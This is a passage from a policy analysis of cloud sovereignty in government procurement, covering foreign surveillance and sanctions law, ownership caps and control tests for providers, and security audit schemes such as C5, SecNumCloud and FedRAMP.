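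The Brennan Center considers the legal effect of the clause settled, because Yahoo resisted a directive during a similar lapse in 2008 and lost. The Congressional Research Service is a little more cautious, noting that the 2008 clause was worded differently and that the appeals court upheld the result without discussing whether the lower court still had jurisdiction. Another challenge is therefore possible, but McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reported that people on all sides of the surveillance debate expect it to fail.

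Congress had not decided whether to renew the law by 18 November. Two days later, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pushing to renew it before the new Congress takes office. The main dispute is whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications, a reform that would not help foreign patients or ministers.

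If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This would protect a private citizen abroad much better than before, but it would help a ministry less, because the Act's definition of a foreign power includes foreign governments and their components. The agency would still have to explain what intelligence it wanted, but it could meet the probable cause requirement by showing that the ministry is part of a foreign government.

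### Powers to forbid a service

Sanctions can force a provider to stop serving a customer. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the US president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then forbid Americans to deal with particular people, organisations or governments. The Treasury keeps the list of sanctioned parties, and no judge has to approve an entry beforehand. A company that wilfully breaks the rules commits a crime, and the individuals responsible can face up to 20 years in prison.

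Most US sanctions programmes bind companies incorporated in the United States and their foreign branches, but not separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries (those on Cuba and Iran are the main exceptions). Bidder B, as a European company, might therefore be free to keep serving a sanctioned ministry, but its US parent could not legally help. B would have to do without American staff, updates and any systems run from the United States, so its separate incorporation would protect the ministry only to the extent that B could run the service alone.

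A home government can also use export controls to restrict who uses a provider's services. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's AI models, and that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. The government did not publish the exact legal basis. Customers would have had trouble predicting this use of export controls from the statutes alone.

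The EU's Blocking Statute forbids European companies to obey foreign sanctions laws, but only those listed in its annex, for many years mostly American measures against Cuba and Iran. If the EU extended the list, it could punish B for cutting off a customer, but it would have no practical way to make an engineer in Seattle write a security patch.

### What European law can stop

Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data has force in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement. This is usually a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one country's authorities ask another's to collect the evidence. An American warrant sent straight to B does not qualify. The GDPR allows transfers on other grounds, but these are narrow, and a company that transfers data without a valid ground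 risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

None of this cancels the warrant in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice accepts that a provider may have to choose which country's law to break. Still, Article 48 helps the provider in an American court, because a judge weighing comity can consider the penalties the provider faces at home. The argument would be stronger if European regulators regularly imposed such penalties.

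Article 48 covers only personal data. For other data, including most model weights, Article 32 of the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to take adequate steps against foreign government access that would conflict with European or national law. A ministry can at least ask bidders in a tender to describe those steps.

Two European courts have also judged American surveillance law. In the Schrems II judgment of July 2020, the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, which let companies send personal data to the United States. The judges found that section 702 and related programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no effective remedy in the United States. They kept standard contract clauses as another way to send data abroad, but exporters must check whether the destination country's law undermines the clauses.

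President Biden responded in October 2022 with an executive order that required surveillance to be necessary and proportionate and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints. On that basis, the European Commission approved a replacement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it and lost in September 2025. The General Court accepted that the American court was independent enough and that its review after bulk collection could make up for the lack of a judge's approval beforehand.

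That judgment is less reassuring than the result suggests, because the General Court assessed American law as it stood in July 2023. In January 2025, the Trump administration removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which helps supervise the safeguards. A future president could also revoke the executive order without Congress. Latombe has appealed to the Court of Justice, which struck down two earlier arrangements.

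The framework was in force when the European Commission proposed CADA in June 2026, but the Commission wrote that the framework "does not remove sovereignty concerns" about dependence on foreign providers. This is right, because the framework only governs whether a company may send personal data to the United States. It does not prevent an American order for data that has never left Frankfurt, or a sanctions order that stops the service.

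### Microsoft's answer in full

This conflict of laws is the background to Anton Carniaux's testimony to the French Senate in June 2025. Senators investigating public procurement asked whether he could guarantee that data entrusted to Microsoft through UGAP, the state's central purchasing body, would not be transferred without the French authorities' explicit agreement. He could not, but added that no such transfer had ever happened.

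He also said that Microsoft's lawyers check whether a demand is valid, resist it if it is not, and try to have the authorities ask the customer instead. If the demand is well founded, he said, the company has to comply. Since 2020, Microsoft has promised to challenge such demands whenever it has a lawful basis. In April 2025, it also promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations, and to keep a backup of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost.

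All of this is consistent with the law as the U.S. Department of Justice describes it. The company can promise to challenge an order in court, which gains time and may defeat a badly drafted order, but it cannot promise to win. An honest witness from Amazon or Google would have had to give the senators much the same answer. Similarly, a French company could not promise a foreign customer that French judges would never ask for the customer's data.

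### China, Australia and Britain

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is much shorter and vaguer than the American statutes. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep what they know of it secret. Huawei gave American regulators an opinion from a Chinese law firm, Zhong Lun, which argued that Chinese law did not let the state force the company to plant spying tools in its equipment. Even if the firm read the statutes correctly, its argument depends on a Chinese company being able to refuse an intelligence agency and have a court back it, and no such case is widely known.

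Since September 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report a newly discovered flaw to the industry ministry within two days, and the ministry shares these reports with other state bodies. The state may therefore learn about a flaw in a provider's software before customers have a patch, and its hackers could exploit the flaw without the state sending the provider any order. An intruder can use a shared flaw to reach a town's library system as easily as its tax office, which helps explain why CADA's criteria cover such reporting duties even at level 1, where foreign ownership is allowed.

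CADA's objection applies only to a duty to report flaws before they are known to have been exploited. Without that limit, it would also cover the EU's own Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The European Commission also refers to "laws and practices" and wants independent sources to show that no such duty exists, so a foreign-controlled provider could not rely on the text of a statute alone.

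Democracies have also legislated some very intrusive powers. Australia's critical infrastructure laws let the government compel firms to install monitoring software on systems of national significance. As a last resort, the Australian Signals Directorate can take control of a provider's systems during a serious cyber incident. Its director-general explained the need by citing an unnamed firm of national importance that refused help after an attack and whose network went down again three months later.

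ITIF objects that companies have no clear way to obtain an independent review, and that not even China has such a power. The comparison with China is weak, because a government that can pressure its companies informally has less need to put the power in law. Under Australian law, the minister needs the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister, and must be satisfied that the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself. A foreign ministry that rents from an Australian provider could benefit if the power were used to restore service, but it would have no say in what the agency did with its access.

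Secrecy makes it difficult to know what Britain has demanded of a company. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can order a company to maintain the technical ability to hand over data, and the company may not reveal the order without permission. In early 2025, newspapers reported that Apple had received such an order concerning encrypted cloud backups. Apple withdrew the encryption feature from British users but could not say whether the order existed. The government asked a tribunal to keep even the bare details of the resulting case private, but the tribunal refused.

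ITIF also complains that Britain publishes no transparency reports about its requests to companies. This is partly unfair, because the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees these powers, publishes yearly totals of warrants. But the totals do not show which companies received the warrants, which a buyer would want to know.

### How analysts grade a legal system

A ministry can compare these laws using four tests from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The Board set out the tests in 2020, drawing them from the case law of Europe's highest courts. The table applies them to section 702, together with the safeguards of the 2022 executive order, and to China's National Intelligence Law.

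| Test | Section 702 and the 2022 order | National Intelligence Law |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, precise and public rules | Detailed statute and order; court rulings often appear later, with parts blacked out | Broad duty to cooperate, with few stated limits |
| Necessity and proportionality | Required by the order, but no judge reviews each target | General promise to respect rights |
| Independent oversight | A court reviews the rules every year; the privacy board lost most of its members in 2025 | Supervision mainly inside the state and the party |
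| Effective remedy | Special court; complainants never learn whether agencies had their data | Complaint to higher or supervisory bodies |

The United States comes out clearly ahead, though only the first of its four entries is reasonably strong. It is hard for an evaluator to decide how much a half-met test should count. Europe's judges themselves rejected the American remedy in 2020, then accepted its replacement in 2025.

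The Board also paid for a 2021 study of China, India and Russia by the consultancy Milieu and researchers at KU Leuven. They examined what each country's law allowed, looked for evidence of how the authorities behaved, and found wide exemptions for security agencies in all three. Such studies go out of date quickly. Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022, and India passed a new data protection law in 2023.

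International commitments are easier to check. In December 2022, the EU and the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted a declaration on government access to personal data held by companies. The declaration is not binding, but it sets out seven principles: a legal basis, legitimate aims, prior approval, careful handling of data, transparency, oversight and redress. Because the United States, Britain, Australia and most EU countries have all adopted it, it can help a ministry distinguish between American and Chinese bidders, but not between American and French ones.

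Rule-of-law indices have the advantage of covering nearly every country. The World Justice Project, which produces the best-known one, surveys households and local lawyers about topics such as corruption, the courts and limits on government power. Their answers describe how a state treats people at home, but the ministry's patients would be foreigners abroad. A country's score could therefore rise even while its agencies read more of its allies' email. The difference between home and abroad is large in American law, since the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches did not cover a foreigner's property in another country.

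A country can reasonably rely on an ally against an invasion and still prefer that the ally not hold its cabinet papers, because allies spy on one another. In 2013, German media reported that American intelligence had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, and Germany stayed in NATO. ITIF disagrees, calling it contradictory for countries to trust each other with their defence but distrust each other's cloud firms.

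### From a legal power to its use

Even if American law lets an agency demand another country's patient records from a cloud provider, several conditions must hold before the agency can read them. It must want the records and choose to get them through the provider, the order must survive any legal challenge, and the provider must be able to read the data. Statutes are good evidence of whether the order would survive a challenge, but only indirect evidence about the other conditions.

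For criminal cases, the other steps probably make the danger small. A prosecutor is likely to want one suspect's file, and could ask the ministry for it or use a mutual assistance treaty. Since 2017, the Justice Department has advised American prosecutors to seek an organisation's data from the organisation itself, rather than its cloud provider, when practical. Intelligence agencies have stronger reasons to avoid asking the ministry, and they would probably be more interested in its negotiations with a vaccine maker than in patients' blood tests.

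A small yearly risk can matter over a long contract. If the chance of a damaging order is *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a hypothetical 1% a year, that is about 10% over ten years. Independence is especially doubtful for sanctions, because a quarrel between two governments raises the risk in every year it lasts. A ministry should therefore consider how bad relations could plausibly become before the contract ends, as well as how they are when it signs.

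It is also unsafe to assume that a company won't help its government if no law requires it to. Companies sometimes help voluntarily or under informal pressure, and a vague law like China's makes it hard to tell such help from help that is legally required.

Secrecy weakens the evidence further. A US court can forbid a provider from telling a customer about a warrant, and section 702 directives are routinely secret. When a court published its ruling against Yahoo in 2009, it removed the company's name, and the public did not learn that Yahoo had fought the case until 2013. Until then, a search of the public record would have found no sign that Yahoo had received such orders.

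Carniaux's refusal to give the guarantee under oath is strong evidence about the law, because he had every commercial reason to offer it. His statement that no such transfer had happened deserves less weight. It may well be true, but an intelligence directive would go to the parent company, where only a few people with security clearance might know of it, so a legal director in Paris might never hear about it.

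## What company records show about ownership and control

Carniaux couldn't give the French senators a guarantee because an American company owns Microsoft France, so a buyer has to find out who owns or controls every bidder. Company records are fairly easy to obtain, but a buyer who checks only the share register will miss several common forms of control.

### Proof that the local company is real

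At every level, CADA requires the provider to be established in the EU. For the audits that begin at level 2, Annex III of the Commission's proposal lists the evidence to collect, starting with company extracts, tax papers and VAT registration. Auditors should then check that the establishment is "genuine and stable". Leases and utility bills can show that the provider has offices, and employment contracts, payroll records and timesheets can show that permanent staff work there. Financial statements should show that the provider does its banking and accounting only in the EU.

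These records would expose a letterbox company whose real staff are in another country. Payroll records are probably the best evidence, since a company that invented employees would have to pay tax on their salaries. But Bidder B would pass easily, because a hyperscaler's subsidiary has real offices and plenty of staff. Their presence helps the health ministry, since a local court has someone to give orders to if B breaks the contract, but it doesn't show whether B's managers take their instructions from Seattle.

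### Who can decide, and who can block

To establish who controls a provider, auditors should follow the chain of shareholders up to the ultimate owners. They need detailed records on any owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes, and on shareholders who together pass 5% under a voting agreement. If such an owner is a company, the provider should supply a chart of the layers of ownership above it, its articles of association and a register of its directors.

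To see how the provider makes decisions, the auditors then check who appoints its boards, who currently sits on them, and what majority and quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid vote) a strategic decision requires. The Commission counts the power to block a decision as well as the power to impose one. The auditors also list any rights to veto a transfer of shares or to buy more shares later.

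Some forms of control involve no shares. A commercial link counts if it lasts a very long time and gives control similar to ownership, for example a major supply agreement "coupled with structural links". A lender counts if the provider depends on it so heavily that the lender could win concessions in strategic areas. The provider's own management board may be able to rule out any other source of control simply by declaring that none exists, but this is weak evidence unless the auditor can test it.

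If the auditor finds foreign control, the provider should also show that it is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request to hand over customer data or cut off service. This wording supports the strict reading of level 2, because a promise to fight an order in court does not make a company unable to obey it. However, Annex III is only indicative, so a lenient auditor could still accept less. The Parliament and the Council could prevent this by moving the quoted phrase into Annex II.

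The provider should also record every such request and show that it will refuse each one and tell the customer. B could honestly promise this for requests it receives itself, but not for a secret order to its parent company.

If a European provider has a subsidiary abroad, auditors should check that the subsidiary has no privileged accounts on the EU systems and no authority to instruct EU staff. Account lists are good evidence of who has privileged access. A lack of authority over staff is harder to verify, because people often follow requests from colleagues who have no formal power over them.

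### France's ownership caps

SecNumCloud is a qualification that France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to individual cloud services. It involves about 1,200 checks, most of them on ordinary security. The current text, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), is version 3.2, which added protections against non-EU law. Ducellier (2026) reports in *Le cloud privé de Free Pro obtient la qualification SecNumCloud 3.2* that ANSSI was still awarding this version on 1 December 2026. Boero (2026) reports in *Le géant français OVHcloud décroche la prestigieuse qualification SecNumCloud pour son cloud* that a ministerial order has required this framework for the state's sensitive data since August.

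The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU. No single non-EU company may hold more than 24% of its capital or votes, directly or indirectly, and non-EU companies together may not hold more than 39%. Non-EU companies also may not have a veto, or the right to appoint most members of a board, under a contract or the articles of association. If the shares trade on a regulated market, only non-EU holders whose stakes are large enough to require declaration are counted.

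Under other rules, a foreign or foreign-controlled supplier must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data, including logs and administrators' identities. Unless the supplier has its own SecNumCloud qualification, it must also leave the provider with operating autonomy, meaning that the provider can keep the service running with its own skills or with help available from at least two other companies.

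SecNumCloud has looser rules on support than CADA's level 2. Under SecNumCloud, support may come from outside the EU if staff inside the EU control and supervise the access. A qualified provider may also sell services that ANSSI has not qualified, so the ministry has to name the qualified service in its contract.

### Bidder C's shares and its licence

Suppose Bidder C has three shareholders, each with votes in proportion to its shares.

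| Shareholder | Stake (%) | Foreign fraction | Foreign economic stake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic firm | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Foreign software licensor | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| Investment fund | 14 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | | 31 |

C passes both French caps. The licensor holds exactly 24%, the individual limit, and the foreign total of 31% is below the limit of 39%. If the fund had its seat outside the EU, an assessor might count its whole stake as foreign, but C would still pass because the foreign total would be 38%.

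Small changes further up the chain could alter the result. If the licensor also owned a tenth of the fund, its direct and indirect holdings would total 24 + (0.1 × 14) = 25.4%, over the limit. If a foreign investor owned a fifth of the domestic firm, multiplying along the chain would add 0.2 × 62 = 12.4 points and bring the foreign total to 43.4%. An assessor might instead treat the domestic firm as wholly European because Europeans control it, which would leave the total at 31%. The French rule covers indirect holdings but doesn't include a formula for them, so the ministry should ask which method the assessor used.

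The shares also don't show who can block a decision. Suppose C's articles require 80% of the votes to approve a budget or change software supplier. The domestic firm and the fund have 76% between them, so they can't do either without the licensor. A quorum of 80% would have the same effect, since the licensor could stop a vote by staying away. Either clause should count as a forbidden veto under the French rules, but an assessor who searched the documents for the word "veto" might miss it.

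The 39% cap still leaves room for a blocking minority. French law normally requires two thirds of the votes to change the articles of a public limited company, so shareholders with more than a third can stop a change if they act together. The licensor and the fund together have 38%. Their power to block would come from the law, whereas the French text bans only vetoes that come from a contract or the articles.

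The software licence could matter more than any of this. C has nothing to sell without the software, so if the licensor can revoke the licence at 90 days' notice, C may have to follow the licensor's wishes on prices, or even on which customers to serve, even though C's domestic majority can outvote it at every meeting. A CADA auditor could treat the licence as a commercial link that gives control, and the 24% stake as the structural link. However, the requirement of a very long duration fits badly, because the licensor has more leverage when it can end the licence quickly. The time C would need to replace the software is a better measure than the length of the contract.

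Joint ventures can qualify under Annex III, according to a note in the part on software. The note follows a requirement that level 3 providers show they face no unjustified licensing restrictions. Under Annex III, providers should also identify and test alternative software, whereas Annex II requires only a plan. The health ministry should ask to read C's licence and check whether C may keep using and repairing the installed version after the licence ends. Without that right, C's operating autonomy might last only as long as the licensor allowed it.

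### Joint ventures and separated subsidiaries

Four real services show how differently companies have arranged this.

| Service | Owners | What still depends on a US company |
|---|---|---|
| S3NS | Thales, with Google as a minority shareholder | Google's software updates and new services |
| Bleu | Orange and Capgemini | Microsoft's software updates and new services |
| Delos Cloud | SAP, of Germany | Microsoft's software updates and new services |
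| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon, through German companies | Decisions reserved for the owner, and most new software |

ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) qualified S3NS's infrastructure and platform services on 17 December 2025 for three years. It states that they offer protection against non-EU law, so Google's stake must be 24% or less. Bleu's position is less clear. *Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026) reports that Bleu opened for general use in October 2026 with several dozen services, but it did not yet have the qualification in April. A service can be on sale without being qualified, so buyers should check ANSSI's catalogue before relying on the label.

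Some French politicians think ANSSI should not have given such services its label. Before the S3NS decision, a deputy argued in a question published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that S3NS and Bleu only look French and remain dependent on American technology. The deputy feared that buyers would choose them believing their data was safe, which would hold back a truly sovereign alternative.

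Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director general, answered this kind of objection under oath at an April 2026 hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026). He called the term "hybrid" misleading because every qualified service uses some non-European technology, such as operating systems or databases. In his view, the important question is who runs the service. Google has no access to S3NS's data and no part in its daily operation, so it cannot switch the service off.

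Software updates are the obvious way for Google to regain access. Strubel told the deputies that French teams have access to the source code and can inspect and test each update. According to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, S3NS diverts each Google update to a separate environment that holds no customer data, examines the compiled program with automated tools, and compares its behaviour with the previous version before deciding whether to install it.

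About five million components change each year, or nearly 14,000 a day, so people can closely review only a tiny fraction of them. The procedure should catch an update that shuts the service down or sends data to a strange address. It would be much less reliable at catching a subtle flaw planted on purpose, and Strubel admitted that code review cannot find every vulnerability. He also pointed out that French ministries install Microsoft's updates on their own computers almost automatically, which suggests that the risk is not unique to S3NS.

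Strubel largely agreed with the critics about a long loss of updates. He said security would degrade quickly in any cloud, and that nobody has a solution to a general cut-off from American or Chinese technology. This fits the Commission's tender, where the partnership that uses S3NS reached only SEAL-2. The French label is therefore good evidence about compelled access and a sudden shutdown, but it does not prove independence from Google.

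The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which Amazon opened in Germany in January 2026, has nearly the opposite strengths. Amazon runs it through separate German companies with staff in the EU. Amazon says the service can keep running when cut off from the rest of the world, and that European staff can use a copy of the source code in an emergency. If this works, those staff might be able to write their own patches, which would make the service more robust than a joint venture whose engineers have never maintained the software.

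Amazon still owns all of it, so it fails the French caps and could not reach CADA's level 3 unless the United States gained associated status. The German companies are GmbHs, a company type whose shareholders can normally give managers binding instructions. Managers can refuse an instruction that breaks the law, so much would depend on whether European law clearly forbade the parent's instruction. A ministry worried mainly about American warrants should prefer the S3NS arrangement.

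### When the owner changes

Ownership records show who owns a company on a given day, but a cloud contract may last for years, and the owner may change in that time. Solvinity, a Dutch firm, runs the platform that hosts DigiD, the digital identity that people in the Netherlands use to reach tax, pension and medical services. In November 2025, the American IT company Kyndryl announced that it would buy Solvinity. Even the best audit a few months earlier would not have mentioned Kyndryl. Van den Berg and Sterling of Reuters reported a price of €100 million, a small sum for a company that a whole country's public services rely on.

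The Dutch competition authority cleared Kyndryl's purchase of Solvinity in February 2026, since the worries about it were unrelated to competition. The investment screening bureau then advised against the purchase because American authorities could use American law to obtain sensitive information from Solvinity through Kyndryl. Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary responsible, banned it in May. It was the first American acquisition blocked on the bureau's advice since the bureau was created in 2020.

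Solvinity and its majority shareholder asked a Rotterdam court to suspend the ban. The court refused in July because the case was not urgent, as Loyens & Loeff's *Dutch court rejects request to suspend prohibition* explains. The court also found that Aerdts could reasonably see a threat to the public interest, but that she still had to consider whether a less drastic measure would be enough. It criticised her for trying to withhold too much information from third parties with an interest in the case, and ordered her to reimburse their costs and those of the two companies.

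Kyndryl has given up on the Solvinity deal, but the sellers are still pursuing it. Aerdts confirmed the ban in October after further investigation, and Nieuws.nl's *Solvinity-verkoop* (2026) reported on 3 December that the company behind Solvinity had gone to court again.

Solvinity's current majority shareholder, the Luxembourg company Host Lux, represents Vitruvian Partners, according to Telecompaper's *Dutch court upholds ban on Solvinity sale pending appeal decision*. Vitruvian is a private equity firm based in London, so someone who only glanced at the register could wrongly conclude that Solvinity is under EU control. Depending on where Vitruvian's funds have their seat, Solvinity may have been over the French cap on a single non-EU owner before Kyndryl made its offer. The Dutch government objected specifically to American law, so it could consistently accept a British owner and refuse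 an American one, a distinction that a rule with fixed caps would not make.

Screening is a strong protection, but it works only where a law covers the company, and the customer doesn't decide whether to use it. A contract can protect the customer directly. Under SecNumCloud, the provider must tell customers within a month about any change that could affect its protection against non-EU law, and customers can leave without penalty if the service loses its qualification. These terms help a ministry that has an alternative ready. A ministry that hosted something like DigiD would need much longer to move, so it should also ask for notice before a sale closes and for a long period of continued service on the old terms.

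### Letting a foreign owner in on conditions

The Rotterdam court's question about less drastic measures has a well-developed answer in the United States, which lets foreign-owned companies do classified work if they accept limits on their owners. A company first declares any foreign holder of 5% or more of its shares, the same threshold as in CADA's evidence list. It also declares foreign directors, foreign debts and large foreign customers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, then chooses a remedy to match the owner's power:

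- If the foreign shareholder has no right to a board seat, a formal resolution by the board to keep it away from classified work may be enough.
- If it can appoint a director but does not control the company, a security control agreement adds an outside director, who must be an American citizen with a security clearance.
- If it does control the company, a special security agreement lets it stay on the board, with more outside directors and a committee that supervises classified work. Access to the most secret material may need separate approval.
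- Under a proxy agreement, the owner hands its votes to cleared American citizens. It keeps the profits and a say in a few basic matters such as a merger or the sale of the business.

These agreements are better evidence than a provider's own statement that its parent will not interfere. They name the people who hold the votes, and the government can inspect the company and withdraw its clearance. A Dutch version might have given Kyndryl's votes to Dutch citizens and barred its American staff from Solvinity's systems. It would then have been harder for an American court to find that Kyndryl controlled the data.

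The method has limits as a model for cloud contracts. A proxy holder can refuse the parent's instructions, but Bidder B would still depend on the parent for software updates as much as before. The method also needs an agency with enough staff to check every year that the company keeps its promises. The Pentagon has such an agency, but a small country's health ministry would probably have to rely on one in its defence ministry.

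### State influence inside Chinese companies

American mitigation is designed for foreign influence that comes from an owner whose votes somebody else can hold. In China, the state can influence a private company while owning almost none of its shares. In 2021, a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A list of owners with 5% or more would leave this investor out, but an auditor who followed the rest of criterion G would find it, because the right to appoint a director appears in the articles of association and the make-up of the board.

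Other channels of influence hardly appear in company records. Chinese company law requires companies to support the activities of Communist Party organisations among their staff. In 2019, the city of Hangzhou assigned officials to 100 local companies, including Alibaba, which owns one of China's largest cloud businesses. The city said the officials would help with paperwork, and often that may have been all they did. Outsiders have no good way to tell, because minutes don't record a party secretary's advice to a chief executive.

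ITIF wants governments to agree on common criteria for judging how separate a company is from its home government. This is sensible, and the criteria could start with facts a company can document, such as state shareholdings, however small, the state's rights to appoint directors, and government officials who work in its offices. SecNumCloud already lets assessors consider a provider's links with a foreign government.

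Applied evenly, such criteria would also catch some European companies. The French state owns roughly a quarter of Thales, a parent company of S3NS, and a little less of Orange, a parent company of Bleu. A French ministry might find that reassuring, but a Belgian one would have to treat it as the influence of a foreign state, though a friendly one bound by the same EU law.

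## What audits and certificates show

The health ministry cannot learn from company records whether Bidder A patches its servers promptly or whether former employees of Bidder B can still log in. It could ask to inspect the data centres, but no hyperscaler could admit every customer, and few ministries would know what to look for. Most governments therefore rely on an auditor who examines the service and writes one report for all its customers. In Germany, cloud services that handle patient data have needed such a report, called a C5 Type 2 attestation, since 1 July 2025, according to the audit firm Rödl & Partner (2025).

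### How an auditor examines a service

C5 is a catalogue of security criteria from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Auditors can still use the 2020 version, *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020* (2020). The next version, C5:2026, has 168 criteria and applies to audits that start on or after 1 June 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026).

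The provider usually begins by listing the services to be examined and describing how it runs them, including its subcontractors, where it keeps data, and its controls. A control is a specific measure, such as a monthly check of who has administrator rights. The provider's managers sign a statement that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the criteria, and the auditor tests that statement. The ministry should read the list of services first, because a provider whose storage service has a C5 report may also sell an AI service that no auditor has examined.

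The provider also decides whether the audit includes its subcontractors' controls. Auditors call leaving them out a carve-out. If Bidder A rents space in another company's data centre and carves it out, the auditor checks how A supervises the landlord but not the landlord's own controls. The ministry would then need the landlord's own report to find out who has physical access to the servers.

C5's basic criteria suit information with normal protection needs, and providers can add stricter ones for sensitive data. For example, the basic criterion on flaws in the provider's own software lets its staff review the code, while the additional criterion calls for outside experts to review the code or attempt a break-in every year. Two providers with C5 reports may therefore have passed rather different audits.

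A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitable and in place on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often a year. The BSI accepts Type 1 only for a service's first audit, since a provider could get its controls in order just for that date.

Auditors take samples because they can't check every event in a year. Suppose provider A was late in closing the accounts of 5% of departing staff, and the auditor picks 25 departures at random. The chance that all 25 accounts were closed on time is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. If A was late in only 2% of cases, the chance rises to about 60%. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against widespread neglect but weak evidence against rare failures, which matter because an intruder may need only one forgotten account.

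When a test fails, the auditor asks management for the cause and looks for another control that makes up for the failure. If there is one, the overall opinion can still be clean, but the failure stays in the report. The provider adds a reply saying when it noticed the problem and how it plans to fix it. The auditor does not check this reply, so the ministry needs the full reports from this year and last year to see whether the provider made the fixes it promised.

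The provider hires and pays the auditor. According to BSI's *C5 introduction*, the agency neither helps choose auditors nor checks their reports, and it expects customers to order and analyse the report every year. Auditors have a professional licence to protect, but they may lose a client if they are too strict. Because no public body checks the report, a weak audit is likely to go unnoticed unless a customer has the staff to spot it.

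### Comparing one scheme with another

Bidders will often offer certificates from other countries. The table shows FedRAMP, the US federal programme for cloud services, in its older form, Rev5.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What the buyer gets | Usual interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | Cloud security criteria in 17 areas | Detailed report with failed tests | Yearly |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company's system for managing security, with a reference list of 93 controls | Certificate | Three years, with yearly checks |
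| SOC 2 | Criteria from American accountants: security, plus up to four optional topics | Detailed report, usually confidential | Yearly |
| FedRAMP Rev5 | US federal controls: 323 at moderate level, 410 at high | Public listing, with a file for agencies | Monthly scans and a yearly assessment |
| IRAP (Australia) | The government's security manual | Assessor's report without a pass mark | About two years |
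| ISMAP (Japan) | Controls drawn mainly from international standards | Entry in a government register | About yearly |

An ISO 27001 certificate is the easiest to misread. It shows that a company has a working process for finding and treating its security risks, but the company has some freedom to decide which controls those risks require. The BSI warns C5 auditors to weigh results from an ISO certification differently from those of a full C5-style audit. In Australia, by contrast, each agency has had to read the IRAP report and decide for itself since 2020, when the country stopped keeping a central list of certified clouds.

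The number of controls is a poor way to rank the schemes, because it depends on how finely the drafters divided the subject. KPMG notes that C5:2026 has 14 controls on managing encryption keys, up from two in the previous version. Some of the increase is new material, but some probably comes from splitting old criteria.

ITIF wants governments to map their schemes to one another so that an audit in one country can count in another. The BSI publishes mapping tables, but warns that a match may show only that two criteria concern the same topic, and it does not accept a reference to another standard on its own. Sharing the auditor's records seems a safer way to reduce audit costs than sharing the verdict, and C5 already allows it. The savings matter most to firms like Bidder A. heise online points out in *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* that the cost of a C5 audit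 favours established companies. A small firm may therefore lack a report for reasons unrelated to its security.

The EU has tried to replace the national schemes with a single one, the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS). ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, published a first draft in December 2020 with basic, substantial and high levels. France then pressed for the high level to require a European headquarters and protection from non-EU law, much as SecNumCloud does. Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden were among the governments that objected. They feared losing access to the best services and doubted that a technical certificate should settle a political question.

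A 2024 draft of the EUCS dropped the sovereignty clauses, and supporters of those clauses turned against the scheme. The EUCS was still a draft in January 2026, when the Commission proposed revising the law behind it. In June, the Commission put conditions on foreign control into CADA instead. Germany has meanwhile included the EUCS requirements for the substantial level in C5:2026. An auditor can therefore test a provider's service against much of the EUCS, but the result does not have the EU-wide legal standing that the scheme was meant to give.

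### How Microsoft's GCC High got its authorisation

Under FedRAMP, unlike C5, a government office reads the audit. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, used internal FedRAMP records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors to reconstruct how that office handled GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for agencies with sensitive data.

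Microsoft hired an outside assessor, as the rules require. The Justice Department then did its own review, accepted the product in early 2020 and began using it. FedRAMP's review started that April and should have been close to a formality. But the reviewers wanted diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where it was encrypted. Microsoft said this was too hard for every service, so the two sides agreed to start with email. Months later, the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where encryption began and ended.

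The reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. John Bergin, who handled the matter for Microsoft, replied that there was no standard for such drawings, so something was always missing.

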